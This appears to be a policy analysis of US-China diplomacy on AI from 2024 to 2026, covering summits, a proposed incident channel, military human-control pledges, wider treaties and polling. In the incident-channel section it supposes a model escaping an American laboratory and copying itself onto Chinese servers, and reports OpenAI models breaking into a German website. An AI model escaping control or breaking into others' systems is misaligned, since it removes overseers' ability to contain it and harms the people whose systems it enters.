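American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their official accounts of the meeting. It was a political commitment, with no inspections and no agreed way for either side to show that it was complying.

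Under President Trump, AI became a regular item at summits. He met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the American side's work on AI, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later, he was discussing a channel for AI emergencies with Chinese officials. Xinhua described the wider consultations as candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

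At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, meet again in November and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' published texts side by side, and they are almost identical. The Chinese text calls the technology "AI", while the American text uses Trump's term, "SI", which the White House said both sides had agreed to use, as Berkowitz reported.

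The difference in wording is harmless, since both terms cover AI in general. Neither text mentions a limit on what either country may build.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) covers AI in two sentences. It also reports that the Chinese and U.S. armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military scare, though it isn't specifically about AI.

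The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the Trump-Xi summit brought "no specific new AI developments" (Jordan Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who said the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel could do

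The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for preventing a loss of control. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and began copying itself onto Chinese servers, a quick warning could help Chinese engineers contain it and stop the Chinese government from mistaking the intrusion for an American attack.

For now the channel is mostly an intention. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Two months later that was still true, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised in a binding agreement to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

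A channel between governments is also of little use unless companies have to tell their own governments about incidents. OpenAI kept its models' break-in at a German website from the public for weeks. This channel connects only two countries, so it would not have helped Germany.

Finally, a crisis call only helps if the other government answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. A government is most likely to ignore a call when relations are at their worst, which is also when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

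### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, a week before leaving for China, Bessent said the two countries expected to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models ahead of release and how they make sure people stay in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could slightly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since a test that detects a dangerous model in the US should also work in China. But sharing test methods doesn't oblige anyone to run the tests or act on a bad result.

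After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought there should be at least some minimum guardrails (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He said they hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant.

The official Chinese account is shorter and describes no such agreement. One sentence in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives Xi's opinion that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article also says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship in general, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements. It doesn't mention guardrails, military AI or a session of the new dialogue.

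A day later Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both leaders agreed to this, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence is weaker, because both governments recorded the Lima statement, while the evidence for the reported Shenzhen agreement comes from a television interview in which Bessent was describing the trip's achievements. A week later neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

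Xi may well have said something like this, since it fits China's stated position on human control. The two sides may also have deliberately left it vague. But until Beijing confirms it, other governments should treat it as an American account of a conversation.

None of the steps since 2024 is legally binding:

| Step | Who has put it on record | What anyone can check | What it might help prevent |
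|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch (Lima, 2024) | Both governments | Nothing | A nuclear war that an AI system starts |
| AI dialogue (Washington, 2026) | Both governments | Whether officials meet | Loss of control, indirectly |
| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Both governments | Whether the channel exists | Loss of control, and wars that begin by mistake |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen, 2026) | Trump, in an interview | Nothing | Impossible to say without a definition |
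| Human involvement in major military action (Shenzhen, 2026) | Bessent, in interviews | Nothing | An attack that no person ordered |

The promise about military decisions concerns who makes them, and mostly doesn't restrict the use of superintelligence against other countries. A president who ordered a superintelligence to disable another country's power grid would be keeping the promise. So would a general who approved a plan and then let AI systems carry out ten thousand intrusions. The word "major" weakens the promise further, because a government could describe almost any cyber operation as minor. The victim of an attack couldn't check whether a person had approved it, since it would look much the same from outside either way.

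The promise would do more to prevent accidents, which both countries want to avoid. If both armed forces actually kept people in charge, an AI system that malfunctioned or misread a radar signal would be less likely to start a war.

### Evidence that neither country is ready for limits

On the day Trump spoke about guardrails, he also said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress superintelligence, according to BigGo Finance. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to Jordan Mills, he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and pointed to the Justice Department as the main safeguard. His administration has since become much stricter with American companies than these remarks suggest, so they may be a poor guide to what he would accept, though they are still what Chinese negotiators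 hear.

American officials have also objected to international AI rules in principle. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That objection would apply to a treaty with an independent agency, but might not apply to one enforced by the two superpowers.

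Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new controls also cover data centres in third countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the promise about military decisions. He is probably right about that promise, since a country can compete fiercely and still keep people in charge of its missiles.

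The same isn't true of a ban on building superintelligence. Export controls may strengthen America's negotiating position, and China would take longer to break out of a treaty if it had fewer chips. But Bessent said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He thought it was many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will have to track chips from Chinese factories as well as from the few foreign ones, and threatening to cut off supplies will have little effect on China or its customers.

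*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks both sides prefer to begin with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. This approach is sensible, but it leaves AI, the hardest subject, until last, even though AI is moving faster than the trade talks.

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI for several years. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. A government-backed safety framework published that September discussed AI systems escaping human control. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. At least some officials in Beijing therefore take the subject seriously, and China appears willing to discuss it.

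It is much harder to tell how far these worries affect policy. Any government can support the phrase "human control", and it commits China to no particular limit. China also has diplomatic reasons to look responsible, especially to poorer countries that want a share of the technology, while the US government rejects global rules. Meanwhile, China's "AI Plus" policy, announced in August 2025, urges nearly every industry to adopt AI as fast as possible.

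The short statement from Shenzhen is compatible with both readings. A leader who feared superintelligence might say little in public while negotiators worked, and so might one who considered it an American obsession. A better test would be a concession that China would be reluctant to make, such as letting foreign experts examine one of its models before release or reporting its large training runs. Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to do either.

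### Agreements among larger groups

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention comes closest to a general AI treaty. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign it, though it binds only those that ratify it. China took no part in drafting it.

The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to pause or ban some uses, but each government makes that decision itself. The convention sets no limit on how capable a system may be. It also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work, so it would not cover a military superintelligence project. It might encourage careful testing of civilian systems, which could slightly reduce the risk of losing control of them, but it does almost nothing to prevent hostile use.

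Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but the commitments made there on AI are very weak. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, both without a vote. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel could help governments reach a shared view of the risk, but its mandate covers only non-military AI.

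Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval, in a separate forum in Geneva. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they decided to start drafting rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments left open whether it would be binding. The United States had wanted a longer process ending in a nonbinding document, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so either country could block the result.

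Of these efforts, the weapons talks deal most directly with the use of AI against other countries. A strong agreement would apply to drones and missiles that choose their own targets, but probably not to a superintelligence that broke into banks or designed new weapons for human soldiers to fire.

The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also signed a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists UN reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war as the areas of agreement. The list does not include AI, though the talks on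 nuclear risks would be a natural place to discuss whether AI could threaten a country's deterrent.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The G20's membership suits an AI agreement better than that of most bodies. It includes both main AI builders, six of the nine nuclear powers, Japan and South Korea. The European Union represents the Netherlands. Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not members. The group works by consensus and its statements aren't binding, so it could launch negotiations but couldn't enforce an agreement.

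### What voters think

Few polls have asked about an international agreement on superintelligence. The nearest well-known example is a 2019 YouGov poll in ten European countries, in which 73% of respondents said their government should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. YouGov ran the poll for a campaign that wants such a ban, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

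Survey questions about superintelligence itself usually don't mention other countries. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Many of them might support a treaty, but they weren't asked whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or whether they would still want to wait if China didn't. A treaty would probably win or lose Senate votes on those two questions.
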